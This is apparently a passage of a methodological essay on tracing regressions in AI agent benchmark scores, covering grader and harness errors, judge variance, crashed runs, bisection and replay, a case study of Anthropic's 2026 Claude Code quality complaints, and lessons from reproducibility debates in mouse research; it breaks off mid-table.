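A large example comes from HAL, a public leaderboard that tests models in several harnesses. On the TAU-bench airline tasks that involve the database, nine models scored 13 points lower on average in HAL's general-purpose harness than in one written for the benchmark. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) traced the gap to how runs ended. TAU-bench grades a run only after a formal ending, such as a transfer to a human employee or a closing signal from the simulated customer. The general-purpose harness often sent a final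 message and quit without either. Only 51% of its runs reached the grader, compared with 98% for the other harness, and HAL recorded ungraded runs as failures.

Liu graded the missing runs from their logs, without rerunning any agent. The general-purpose harness's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, and the average gap disappeared. HAL's maintainers reproduced the error and added a warning to the leaderboard. Liu recommends publishing every score with the share of runs that reached the grader, a figure that would have exposed this problem immediately.

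Regrading can produce wrong scores. Liu rescored four old files of telephone-support runs with a newer version of the related benchmark τ²-bench, and the scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The software had misidentified the kind of agent in the files and rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools, but it still produced a final score and reported no error. The team should therefore first check that the old grader reproduces the old scores.

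Even when rescoring saved samples reproduces every score, it shows only that the grader is stable, because it can't reveal a check that was missing both times. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) rescored 10,350 saved samples and reproduced every recorded score, but its audit found that 22 of its 142 tasks lacked checks for harm in one version of the environment.

### When the grader is a language model

A judging model may give different verdicts on the same transcript. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured this on a benchmark of 258 tasks involving images and simulated phone apps. They ran two agents through the whole benchmark three times, then had the judge score one fixed set of each agent's runs three times.

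| Agent | Standard deviation, whole test repeated | Standard deviation, only judging repeated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.21 points | 0.95 points |
| KIMI 2.6 | 0.70 points | 0.79 points |

Subtracting the judge's variance from the total does not reliably show how much the rest of the test varies. For GPT-5.4, it gives $1.21^2 - 0.95^2 = 0.56$, or a standard deviation of 0.75 points, but for KIMI 2.6, it gives $0.70^2 - 0.79^2 = -0.13$, and a variance cannot be negative.

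A change in configuration probably doesn't explain the difference between the two columns. Ma and colleagues call the GPT-5.4 agent "thinking-high" in the first experiment and "code-exec" in the second, but both labels can apply to one agent, because thinking-high is a reasoning setting and code-exec is the benchmark's default way of calling tools. The first judging of GPT-5.4 also works out at 41.5%, the same as the main result for thinking-high. The tasks may differ slightly, however, since the percentages from the repeated judging fit a set of 265 tasks rather than 258.

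The number of repeats is a bigger problem. With three values from a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to more than six times it. If the judge and the rest of the test contributed equally to the variance, an experiment with three repeats of the judging alone and three of the whole test would still find a larger standard deviation for the judge one time in three. Ma and colleagues don't subtract the judge's variance from the total. They conclude only that both sources of variation are small, which the data support better.

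The team can also compare verdicts from the same repeats task by task. If a judge changes its verdict on 5% of 258 tasks between two readings, those changes alone would give the total a standard deviation of about one point, close to the figures in the table. The team can then read those 13 or so transcripts to see what made them hard to judge.

Switching to a different judge can change the score much more than rerunning the same one. The same GPT-5.4 runs scored 41.5% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge, 46.4% with Gemini 3.0 Flash and 47.2% with a Qwen model.

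### Counting runs that crashed

Some runs end without a gradable result because a container ran out of memory or a service didn't respond. The rule for counting these runs can produce a false regression or hide a real one, so the team should choose it before comparing scores.

Suppose the old model passes 62 of 100 runs. The new model passes 57, fails 33 and runs out of memory in the other ten because it tends to install large packages. Dropping the crashed runs gives the new model 57 out of 90, or 63%, which turns a five-point drop into a one-point gain. Retrying them until they finish has much the same effect. Both methods remove failures that the model's own behaviour caused. But if an outage at the provider caused the ten crashes, counting them as failures would unfairly penalise the new model.

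Benchmarks differ in which failures they count against the agent. Mustahsan and colleagues counted unrecoverable errors, such as timeouts, as wrong answers because users would experience them that way. *InfraBench* (2026), in which agents repair networks and servers, retries failures that occur before the agent starts and scores everything after that, so an agent can't get another attempt by breaking its own environment. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) scores timeouts and memory crashes as the agent's failures. It did not score 108 runs cancelled by the infrastructure or 18 infrastructure runtime errors, and filled the gaps with continuations or new runs.

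Error messages often don't reveal the cause of a failure. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), a supply-chain simulation, the software treated a failed call to the model as a decision to order nothing. GPT-6 Luna's calls failed because of environmental noise. The account was limited to 20 requests per minute, and the failures stopped once the software stayed within that limit. DeepSeek's seven failures came from the model and its settings, because each time it used its entire allowance of 12,000 tokens on hidden reasoning and never wrote an answer.

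Some faults don't cause a crash. In a robotics project, the service that processed camera images went offline, the agent correctly reported that it couldn't see, and the grader marked the run as a failure. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) now treats any run with such a connection error as inconclusive, even if it passed.

When a team checks runs for environmental noise and reruns the affected ones, it is important to include the passes, because rerunning only failures inflates the score. Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time and a harmless network warning appears in ten of its 100 runs, six passes and four failures. If the team reruns only the four failures, two or three will probably pass, and the score will rise to about 62% even though the warning caused none of the failures.

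Simulated users also need to be checked for errors. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) audited 1,910 exchanges and found that 11% of the simulated user's decisions were wrong. It excluded a run only if the mistake could have affected a requirement the agent failed.

Some cases will remain ambiguous, so the team should report that 57 of 100 planned runs passed, that 57 of 90 completed runs passed, and that ten ran out of memory. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports coverage this way, with 2,062 of 2,073 planned runs scored in its additional experiments. If both pass rates drop, the treatment of crashes doesn't explain it. If only one does, the team should investigate the crashes next. The team should also report any change in the number of crashes, though many crashed runs would have failed anyway, as they did in Anthropic's memory experiment.

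### Crossing the model with the harness

If the drop remains, the team runs all four combinations of old and new model with old and new harness, keeping the tasks, environment and grader the same. The table shows two possible sets of success rates, in percent.

| Model | Harness | Harness defect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 62 | 62 |
| New | Old | 62 | 63 |
| Old | New | 57 | 61 |
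| New | New | 57 | 54 |

In the column headed "Harness defect", changing the harness lowers the score by five points with either model, and switching models doesn't affect the score with either harness. The team can stop investigating the model and look at what changed in the harness.

The "Interaction" column is harder to interpret. Starting from the old setup, the new model adds one point and the new harness costs one. If these effects simply added up, the fully new setup would score 62%, but it scores 54%. The difference is the interaction:

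$$54 - 63 - 61 + 62 = -8$$

A fault like this appears only when the model and the harness are both new. For example, the new model might request several tools in one reply, while the new harness carries out only the first request. The old model never triggers the defect because it requests one tool at a time, and the old harness carries out every request.

Testing one change at a time would miss this fault. The model team could show that its update works well with the old harness, and the harness team could show that its update lowers the score by only one point with the old model. After the joint release, going back to the old harness raises the score by nine points and going back to the old model raises it by seven, so each team could blame the other. It makes more sense to ask which part is easier to fix.

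Published results show that interactions between model and harness are real but vary greatly in size. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) found clear evidence that the effect of the harness differed between models (p < 0.0001). In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), the interaction accounted for only 0.5% of the variance in safety scores, yet changing the harness shifted one model's score on one benchmark by 47.5 points. An interaction that is small on average can therefore still be large for a particular model and harness.

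Interactions also take many runs to measure, because the estimate contains the noise of four scores. With 500 tasks and an average $p(1-p)$ of 0.10, as in the earlier power calculations, one pass of each combination gives the interaction a standard error of 2.8 points. An interaction of eight points would stand out, but detecting one of two points with 80% power would take 16 passes of each combination, or 32,000 runs, four times as many as detecting a two-point difference between two configurations.

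Score differences on small sets of tasks can be misleading. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models in four harnesses on 15 tasks each, and one model's score varied by up to 27 points between harnesses. But one combination's score rose from 73% to 87% when it was rerun unchanged.

Even a clear harness effect may depend on the environment. Buchanan and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in the Codex harness than in Terminus-2 under Terminal-Bench's standard time limits. Most of the gap disappeared when they allowed up to 32 times the standard time, so Terminus-2 had scored lower mainly because it was slower. If a new harness causes more timeouts, the team should repeat the comparison with a longer limit before looking for a defect in the code.

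### Interleaving the runs

The order of the runs matters as much as the choice of combinations. Suppose that changing the model or the harness has no effect, but heavy traffic at the provider lowers every score by five points on Tuesday. If the team tests the old harness on Monday and the new one on Tuesday, both models will score 62 with the old harness and 57 with the new one, the same pattern that a harness defect would produce.

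To prevent this, the team interleaves the runs. It runs all four combinations on one task within a short period and in random order, then moves on to the next task. A slow hour then affects all four about equally, so most of its effect cancels out when the team compares scores. Each run needs its own fresh container, and the four should not compete for a shared request limit.

Interleaving doesn't remove noise that affects one combination more than the others. A harness that sends more requests will reach a rate limit sooner, and a slower one will time out more often when the provider is busy. The team should therefore compare scores, errors and response times across the four combinations.

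Rerunning the old model with the old harness also checks for changes in the environment. If this combination scored 62% last month and scores 57% today, neither the new model nor the new harness can explain the drop. The likely causes are the environment or an unannounced change the provider made to the old model, and the endpoint tests described earlier can help tell these apart. If all four combinations score close to 57% today, the updates probably didn't cause the drop. The team has to make this comparison before the provider retires the old model.

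### Bisecting the versions

Once the team knows the harness is responsible, it can look for the change that introduced the defect by bisection, which starts with testing the version halfway between the old one and the new one. If that version scores well, the defect came later, and if it scores badly, the defect was already there. Each test halves the number of candidates, so six tests are enough to find the change among 64.

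A test for an ordinary software bug gives a definite answer, but here the team has to decide whether a noisy score is closer to 62% or 57%, and one wrong decision sends the search into the wrong half of the versions. If the team runs the 500 tasks once per version and sets the dividing line at 59.5%, each decision has about a 4% chance of being wrong, and the whole search has a 21% chance of going wrong. Running the tasks twice per version reduces the chance for the whole search to about 4%, but takes 6,000 runs. The team should then confirm the result with fresh runs of the versions just before and just after the suspected change.

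If the fault comes from an interaction between the new model and the harness, the team must keep the new model in place while it bisects the harness, since every harness version would look fine with the old model. Bisection also assumes that a single change caused the drop. If two changes each lowered the score by 2.5 points, the versions between them would score right at the cutoff between good and bad.

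The search for the cause should include everything that changed with the harness, such as prompts, tool definitions and the lock file. It usually can't include the changes within a hosted model, because customers have access only to released versions. If the model is responsible, the team can still test the model's settings one at a time.

### Replaying a run from the middle

Once bisection has found the version that introduced a fault, replay can find where in a run the fault causes harm. The team restores the environment and conversation to their state just before a chosen step, then lets the agent continue several times with each harness. If the old harness succeeds in eight of ten continuations and the new one in two of ten, the new harness must be causing harm after that point. If both almost always fail, the decisive mistake probably came earlier, and the team can try an earlier step.

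A continuation may succeed simply because the agent got a second chance. Canale and Soulis deal with this in a benchmark that asks AI models to repair failed runs by changing one action. They restore the state before step $t$, replace the agent's action $a_t$ with the proposed action $a'$, and let the same agent finish the task five times. They also replay the original action five times as a placebo. The score is the difference between the two success rates:

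$$\hat{\rho}(t,a') = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}Y_j(t,a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}Y_j(t,a_t)$$

$Y_j$ is 1 if continuation $j$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. Grok 4.7 did best of the 13 models, raising the success rate on 62 failed runs by 51 percentage points over the placebo, but its lead over the other models was not statistically significant. Canale and Soulis had selected runs that the agent rarely rescued by itself, and the placebo success rate averaged 3.5%.

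The placebo is essential when runs are less carefully selected. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if at least one of several replacement actions leads to success. If an agent would recover 20% of the time anyway, five attempts with replacements that did nothing would still include at least one success 67% of the time. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead resamples the step from the same model and measures how the distribution of outcomes changes.

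Restoring the state exactly is hard. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, by executing the agents' saved code. With the declared settings, 42 runs reproduced the original printed output, database changes and test results. Also resetting the random number generator before every step raised that to 68. Of the 26 runs that matched only after the reset, most had differed only in printed text about when login tokens expired, and just four had different data in the database.

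Two replays with identical databases can still diverge. In one such pair, the same password-reset request produced different records because the random number generators were in different states. AppWorld also kept its list of cancelled login tokens in memory, outside the database. A stored midpoint should therefore include the random state and the memory of running programs as well as the files. To continue a run in a different harness, the team also has to convert the conversation into a format that harness accepts.

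### Reading transcripts and locating the failing step

Reading transcripts is often the quickest way to get an idea of what went wrong. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* recommends running a task five times and looking for what the failures have in common. In one example, GPT-5 kept opening files in nano, a text editor designed for a person at a keyboard, and then couldn't use it. It helps to compare failures with successes on the same task, since an odd habit that appears in both may be harmless. It also helps to hide which version produced each transcript from whoever is reading them.

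Transcripts can contain recording errors. When TAU-bench grades a run, it performs the correct actions in the agent's environment, and HAL's archive stored these as if the agent had taken them. Liu found these grading actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of those records, the agent had used no tools, but the record showed the complete correct sequence.

Reading thousands of long transcripts takes a lot of time, so researchers are trying to automate the search for the decisive error. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. In each run, people marked the earliest decisive error that the agent never repaired and the part of the system responsible for it, such as the planner. Half of these errors came at least 48 steps before the end of the run.

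Zhang and colleagues' own method performed best, finding the exact step containing the error in 24.1% of runs and coming within five steps in 37.4%. The best of the five existing methods found the exact step in 13.2%. Another, which repeatedly asked a model which half of the log contained the error, found it in 3.4%. The new method correctly named the responsible part in 51.1% of runs, but always guessing the part most often responsible in each type of task would have been right in about 40%. All these results come from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

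People find the task difficult too. Two annotators who independently marked the same run chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and experts had to settle the disagreements, so some of the methods' apparent errors may be defensible alternative answers. Zhang and colleagues also excluded runs that ended because of infrastructure faults, so their results don't show whether these methods can distinguish an environmental fault from an agent's mistake. A team that uses such a method should treat the step it identifies as a starting point for a replay, and check whether changing that step improves the outcome more than a placebo change does.

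## Why were three changes to Claude Code in 2026 hard to trace?

Anthropic faced this problem in the spring of 2026 with Claude Code, a harness that programmers use to code with Claude models, usually in a terminal. From early March, users complained that Claude Code had become forgetful and careless, and some suspected Anthropic of secretly weakening the model. On April 23, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. The changes did not affect customers who called the models directly through the API.

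### Lower effort, lost reasoning and shorter answers

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model's reasoning at high effort sometimes took so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had produced slightly worse results but much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7 after users said they preferred the higher setting.

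On March 26, Anthropic introduced a bug while trying to make idle sessions cheaper to resume. The model's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so the model can see why it made each edit. The provider also caches a processed copy of the conversation so the next request costs less. After an hour without activity that copy has expired, and Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once at that point to shorten the conversation. Instead, once a session had been idle for an hour, Claude Code had the API discard all but the latest block of reasoning on every later turn. The agent kept working but gradually lost the reasons for what it was doing. It repeated itself and chose odd tools. Each deletion also made the cached copy unusable, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits early. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

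On April 16, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length, and added a length limit to the system prompt. The limit was 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic removed the limit on April 20, after further tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, concluded in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) that the harness was to blame, not the models. This is right about the bug, but reasoning effort is a model setting, even if the harness chooses its default. A test that changed only the effort would therefore show the same loss in another harness.

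### How separate faults looked like one decline

The effort change lasted longer for some customers than the dates in Anthropic's report suggest. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) shows that the April 7 release restored high effort for Team and Enterprise plans, API-key users and customers of cloud platforms. Pro and Max subscribers got it back only on April 22, according to NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117*. A weekly digest from Anthropic also lists that change among the releases of April 20 to 24.

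The table shows which changes could have affected two subscribers who stayed on Opus 4.6 and never touched the effort setting.

| Dates in 2026 | Team plan | Max plan |
|---|---|---|
| March 4–25 | Medium effort | Medium effort |
| March 26–April 6 | Medium effort, idle-session bug | Medium effort, idle-session bug |
| April 7–9 | Idle-session bug | Medium effort, idle-session bug |
| April 10–15 | None | Medium effort |
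| April 16–19 | Length limit | Medium effort, length limit |
| April 20–21 | None | Medium effort |

A third user who had set the effort to high and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing before April 16. Together, such reports made the product seem to be getting worse for many people at different times and in different ways. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback.

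Other changes on the same days made the causes harder to separate:

- The March 4 release also removed two older models from Claude Code on Anthropic's own API. According to NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*, it automatically moved users who had pinned them to Opus 4.6.
- On March 26, the day the bug appeared, Anthropic announced that Free, Pro and Max users would use up their session limits faster at peak hours. It expected about 7% of users to hit limits they would otherwise have avoided, as VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude?* reports. Limits that ran out early therefore had two possible explanations.
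- The April 10 release that fixed the bug also fixed a separate fault that made some large sessions lose context when users resumed them.
- Anyone who switched to Opus 4.7 on April 16 got a new model and the length limit together.

An average over all sessions also dilutes the effect of a fault that occurs in only some of them. Anthropic has not published the share of sessions with the bug, but if it was 10%, and the success rate in those sessions fell by 20 percentage points, the overall rate would fall by two points. With the variance from the earlier power calculations, a team would need about 4,000 runs of each version to detect that reliably. A test of only resumed sessions would need about 40 runs of each version.

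### Why Anthropic's own tests missed the faults

The idle-session bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and everyday use by staff. Many employees used a build for testing new features, which differed from the public one. An unrelated message-queue experiment on Anthropic's internal servers made the bug harder to reproduce. A change in how Claude Code displays reasoning also suppressed the bug in most terminal sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public build. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

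The bug also appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Such sessions were routine for some users, though Anthropic calls them a corner case. Willison had 11 of them open when he read the report, and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones. Several programmers in the Hacker News discussion of *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described the same habit. A benchmark run that starts a new session and continues without a break would never trigger the bug, however many times a team repeated the run.

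Anthropic tested the length limit internally for several weeks and found no regression on the evaluations it had chosen. The 3% drop appeared only in the broader set used for the investigation, on one evaluation, for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic does not report the number of runs or a confidence interval, or say whether 3% means percentage points. Chance is a less likely explanation because both models showed the drop, and removing two sentences from a prompt takes little effort, so acting quickly was reasonable.

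Anthropic had measured a small loss from the lower effort in its internal evaluations and accepted it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* nevertheless groups this change with the faults that those evaluations failed to catch. Anthropic misjudged how much the loss would matter to users, and more runs of the same tests would not have corrected that.

### Comparisons that could have separated the changes

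The tests described here are an analysis based on Anthropic's account of the causes, not findings or proposals from its report.

To isolate the effort change, a team could run the releases from before and after March 4 on the same tasks, with the same model and effort set to high. If the scores match, and the new release does worse only when effort is left unset, the new default caused the drop. Setting effort explicitly in every test is good practice for comparing models, but it prevents the team from detecting a new default. A team that monitors a finished product therefore also needs some runs with the settings left alone, since most customers don't change them. To vary effort deliberately, the team could run every effort level on tasks of different difficulty and report each group separately, because a small average loss can hide a large loss on the hardest tasks.

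In the pinned comparison for the idle-session bug, the team continues one saved session in both the old and new releases, once immediately and once after more than an hour, with the same model, effort and prompt. Only the new release after the idle hour should do worse, an interaction that a two-by-two test can reveal. The team deliberately varies the length of the pause and runs several turns after each one, because clearing the reasoning once was the intended behaviour and a single turn would not be enough. The team should also repeat the test with the internal and public builds, and with each experiment switched on and off.

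Checking a log of the requests would have taken even less work. The instruction to discard old reasoning should have appeared in only one request after the pause, but the bug made it appear in every one. An engineer could have seen this in a single session, without measuring a success rate.

To test the length limit, the team could keep the release, model and effort fixed and run the same tasks with and without the sentences added to the prompt. Doing this on both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 separates the prompt's effect from the new model's. Varying the tasks exposed the problem, because the first set of evaluations contained too little of whatever the limit harmed.

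### Removing one prompt line at a time

Anthropic found the 3% drop through ablation, which means removing part of a system to see what that part contributes. Its engineers removed individual lines from the system prompt and reran the evaluations.

Ablation is simple but needs many runs. With the same variance as before, detecting a three-point difference takes about 1,750 runs of each version. A 30-line prompt needs 31 versions, the full prompt and 30 that each omit one line, so the test takes about 54,000 runs. As with nightly testing, some false alarms are likely, so the team should test any suspicious line again with fresh runs.

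The effect of one prompt line can also depend on other lines. Anthropic says the length limit caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. Suppose two lines both ask for short answers, and either one is enough to make the model skip useful explanation. Removing only one of them would show no gain, although removing both would. Thirty lines form 435 pairs, which is too many to test them all, but a team can remove related lines as a group.

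Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that later in 2026 the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. This is good evidence that much of the old prompt was unnecessary for the newer models on those tasks. However, the length limit had also shown no measurable loss at first, so the evaluations could have missed a loss here too.

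### The serving faults of 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, attributes similar earlier complaints to a different cause, faults in the systems that run the models. A customer could keep the harness, prompt and model name fixed and still get worse answers.

The longest-lasting fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on August 5, affecting 0.8% of requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among servers made it much worse, and two days later it peaked at 16%. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some users were affected much more than others, and ten repeats from one client might not have been independent.

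A second fault, introduced on August 25, sometimes gave high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The remaining fault was in the step that picks out the most probable tokens before the server samples one. The servers used a faster, approximate method for this step, and a compiler bug could make it drop the most probable token. This happened only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and could depend on whether debugging tools were on. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until late August, when Anthropic removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the underlying problem.

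Anthropic's evaluations missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen problems. Misrouting on Amazon's Bedrock service peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and the nonsense tokens did not affect outside platforms at all. Sending identical requests to Bedrock and Anthropic's API at the same time could therefore have suggested that the servers were at fault. Varying the batch size, where engineers controlled it, could have exposed the compiler bug.

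After the 2025 incident, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing on its production systems. One Hacker News commenter asked why these measures had not caught the 2026 problems. A likely reason is that the API was working properly in 2026, so tests that sent requests straight to it would have missed them. Continuous testing has to use the same harness as customers do, including its defaults and long sessions.

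### Anthropic's remedies and gradual rollout

In April 2026, Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public build. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, continue its ablations, restrict model-specific instructions to the model they were written for, and improve its automated code reviewer. When engineers gave the reviewer all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the idle-session bug and Opus 4.6 did not, although Anthropic does not mention repeating the test. Another Hacker News commenter objected that no code review would have stopped the lower effort and the length limit, because they were deliberate choices. Anthropic did not list tests of resumed sessions among its remedies.

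Anthropic also promised soak periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might make the product less capable. In a gradual rollout, a company gives a change to a small share of users, waits for a set time (the soak period), then expands it if nothing goes wrong. If the company picks the first group at random, it can compare that group with everyone else over the same days, which has the same benefit as interleaving runs.

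Suppose 5% of sessions get the new version and the success rate is around 50%. Detecting a two-point drop with 80% power takes about 5,200 sessions on the new version, or more if many come from the same users. A popular product can collect these quickly, but real sessions have no test script to check whether the agent succeeded, so the company has to rely on weaker signs, such as complaints, undone edits and abandoned tasks. To catch something like the idle-session bug, it also has to wait until enough sessions have gone idle, then analyse those separately.

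Releasing a change to a small group first is not enough to keep faults from reaching other users. Anthropic was already doing this in 2025 when the serving faults got through. Rollouts can also make changes harder to trace, because two customers with the same version number may be using different configurations. The company should record which changes were active in each session and assign overlapping changes independently, so that it can estimate their effects separately.

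### What users could and could not have established

The release notes announced the lower effort and Claude Code displayed a notice, but one programmer who replied to Claude Code's head, Boris Cherny (bcherny), on Hacker News had not noticed the change until the quality of the output collapsed. The other two changes, the clearing of old reasoning and the length limit, were harder to find because the changelog entries for March 26, April 10 and April 16 don't mention them. Outsiders extract Claude Code's system prompts, and Piebald's *claude code system prompts* (2026) tracks them across 157 versions, so a user could at least have looked there for new instructions.

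A user could have saved an old release, turned off automatic updates and run both releases repeatedly on the same tasks at the same effort level. From April 16, users could also have Claude Code log complete API requests and responses, which would supply much of the run record described earlier.

Most of the public evidence was weaker than this. The operators of the BridgeBench benchmark announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, but the earlier test had six tasks and the later one had 30. On the six tasks common to both, the score had dropped by only 2.2 points. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) gives this figure without details of the tasks or the number of repeats.

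The most detailed analysis came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, who studied 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had begun to reason less, to edit code before researching it and to stop too early. Cherny replied that Claude Code no longer stored the raw reasoning in those files, which had probably distorted the analysis. He also pointed to a change on February 9 that let the model decide how long to think. InfoQ notes that the symptoms closely match Anthropic's three causes. But the decline Laurenzo found began in February, before any of the three, so they can explain only the later part of it. Her files also came from ordinary work, where tasks change from week to week.

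A daily benchmark avoids that problem. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* describes one that always uses the latest Claude Code release. It can detect a change in the product, but it needs a second series of runs on an old release to help find the cause. Small drops are also hard to detect in time. Detecting a three-point drop would take 1,750 runs on each side of the change, or 35 days each at 50 tasks a day, and the length limit was in place for only four days.

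Users could not see which experiments Anthropic was running on its servers or how many sessions each fault affected. Anthropic could also switch some behaviour on or off remotely, so the configuration could change even when a user's copy of Claude Code did not. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need information during an incident, not just an explanation weeks later. A dated public list of changes to prompts, defaults and active experiments would have given them a starting point for tracing the faults.

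## When does a single fixed configuration mislead?

A test whose runs never paused would not have exposed Claude Code's idle-session bug, however many times it was repeated, yet many customers left sessions open for hours. Results from one configuration apply to others only if the parts held fixed make little difference. Animal researchers have argued about this assumption for more than 25 years and have run experiments to test it.

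### The standardization fallacy

Laboratories traditionally keep their animals in identical conditions. *Reducing versus Embracing Variation as Strategies for Reproducibility* (2020) gives the historical reasons: fewer confounding factors, fewer animals and easier comparison between institutes. Many researchers also expected identical conditions to make results reproducible.

In 1999, John Crabbe and colleagues ran the same tests on mice in three North American laboratories. *Can animal data predict human outcome?* (2012) recounts that they shipped mice from the same supplier on the same day, and that experimenters at all three sites even wore the same kind of gloves. The laboratories still got different results. Mouse strains differed consistently in general movement, but some differences in anxiety were not consistent, and *The Snark was a Boojum* (2015) notes that even their direction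 could change from one laboratory to another.

In 2000, Hanno Würbel, who studies animal behaviour, gave the name "standardization fallacy" to the belief that stricter standardisation makes results more reproducible. He argued that the more uniform the conditions within a laboratory, the more its results depend on those particular conditions. Würbel, Helene Richter and others then studied varying the conditions within each experiment according to a plan, which they call heterogenisation. In a 2009 study, they regrouped mice from earlier experiments after the fact. Critics objected to the regrouping and doubted that heterogenisation was practical. In a second study, in 2010, they varied two factors across four new experiments and reported almost perfect reproducibility.

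A larger test was less encouraging. *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior* (Richter, Garner and colleagues, 2011) compared two strains in six European laboratories, using 384 mice. In each laboratory, half the mice were 12 weeks old and had nesting material in their cages. The other half were 8 or 16 weeks old and had either a shelter or climbing structures, in all four combinations. Every mouse took the same five behavioural tests, which produced 29 measures.

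For each measure, Richter and colleagues calculated how much the difference between the strains varied from one laboratory to another:

$$F = \frac{\text{variance due to laboratories disagreeing} + \text{residual variance}}{\text{residual variance}}$$

The residual variance comes mainly from differences between mice in the same laboratory. An $F$ of 1 would mean that the laboratories agreed as well as chance allows. Averaged over the 29 published values, $F$ is 6.3 for the standardised mice and 4.8 for the varied ones. The improvement was barely significant (p = 0.049), and was not significant after adjustment for cage position (p = 0.076). In both designs, the strain difference varied significantly between laboratories on 24 of the 29 measures. Richter and colleagues concluded that the effect was too weak to make up for the large differences between laboratories.

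In 2013, Jonker and colleagues and, separately, Wolfinger reanalysed the 2010 experiment and disputed that variation had improved reproducibility. One difficulty is that $F$ falls when the residual variance rises, even if the laboratories disagree exactly as much as before. If disagreement between laboratories contributes a variance of 4 and the residual variance is 1, $F$ is 5. If mixing ages and cages doubles the residual variance to 2, $F$ falls to 3. In the 2011 study, variance within laboratories did rise, on 23 of 29 measures for one strain and 18 for the other.

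Richter and colleagues consider that rise part of the purpose, since it makes a laboratory less likely to mistake a local effect for a general one. This benefit comes from a more realistic error bar, not from closer agreement between results.

Later evidence is mixed. *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples* (2018) and *Heterogenising study samples across testing time improves reproducibility of behavioural data* (2019) both support variation, the second by spreading the tests over time. *Testing the reproducibility of ecological studies on insect behavior* (2025) found that treatment effects in a sawfly and a flour beetle differed between laboratories despite shared protocols, but it also cites a drug study in mice in which shared protocols greatly reduced the variation between laboratories. Shared protocols presumably help much more when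 differences in procedure cause the disagreement than when the cause is something nobody recorded.

### From mice to models

Configurations again correspond to laboratories, and two models correspond to the two strains. Disagreement between laboratories about the strains is then an interaction between model and configuration. The 2011 study also shows the risk of varying only what is easiest to vary. It varied age and cage furniture because they were convenient, but the laboratories also differed in food, lighting, equipment and experimenters. Five wordings of one prompt may be just as poor a substitute for the differences between two harnesses.

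The comparison with animal research fails in some important ways. An object is new to a mouse only once, but an AI system can attempt the same task from a clean start in every configuration. AI testers can therefore compare configurations task by task, which removes much of the noise that animal researchers have to accept. Testers can also copy a prompt, harness or container image exactly, although a hosted model may still change.

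Tests of AI systems can also differ from mouse experiments in purpose. A finding about mouse strains is of little use if it holds only in Giessen, but a company may need to know only that its agent works in the one configuration it ships. Würbel's argument therefore applies more strongly to claims about a model in general than to tests of a single product.

### Changing the harness while the model stays the same

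In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger benchmark related to Terminal-Bench. They ran each combination once per task, for 300 runs. The instructions, test suites and 15-minute time limit were the same throughout, and the system prompts were nearly identical.

| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus, solved | MiniMax M2.5, solved | Qwen, tokens per solved task | MiniMax, tokens per solved task |
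|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |
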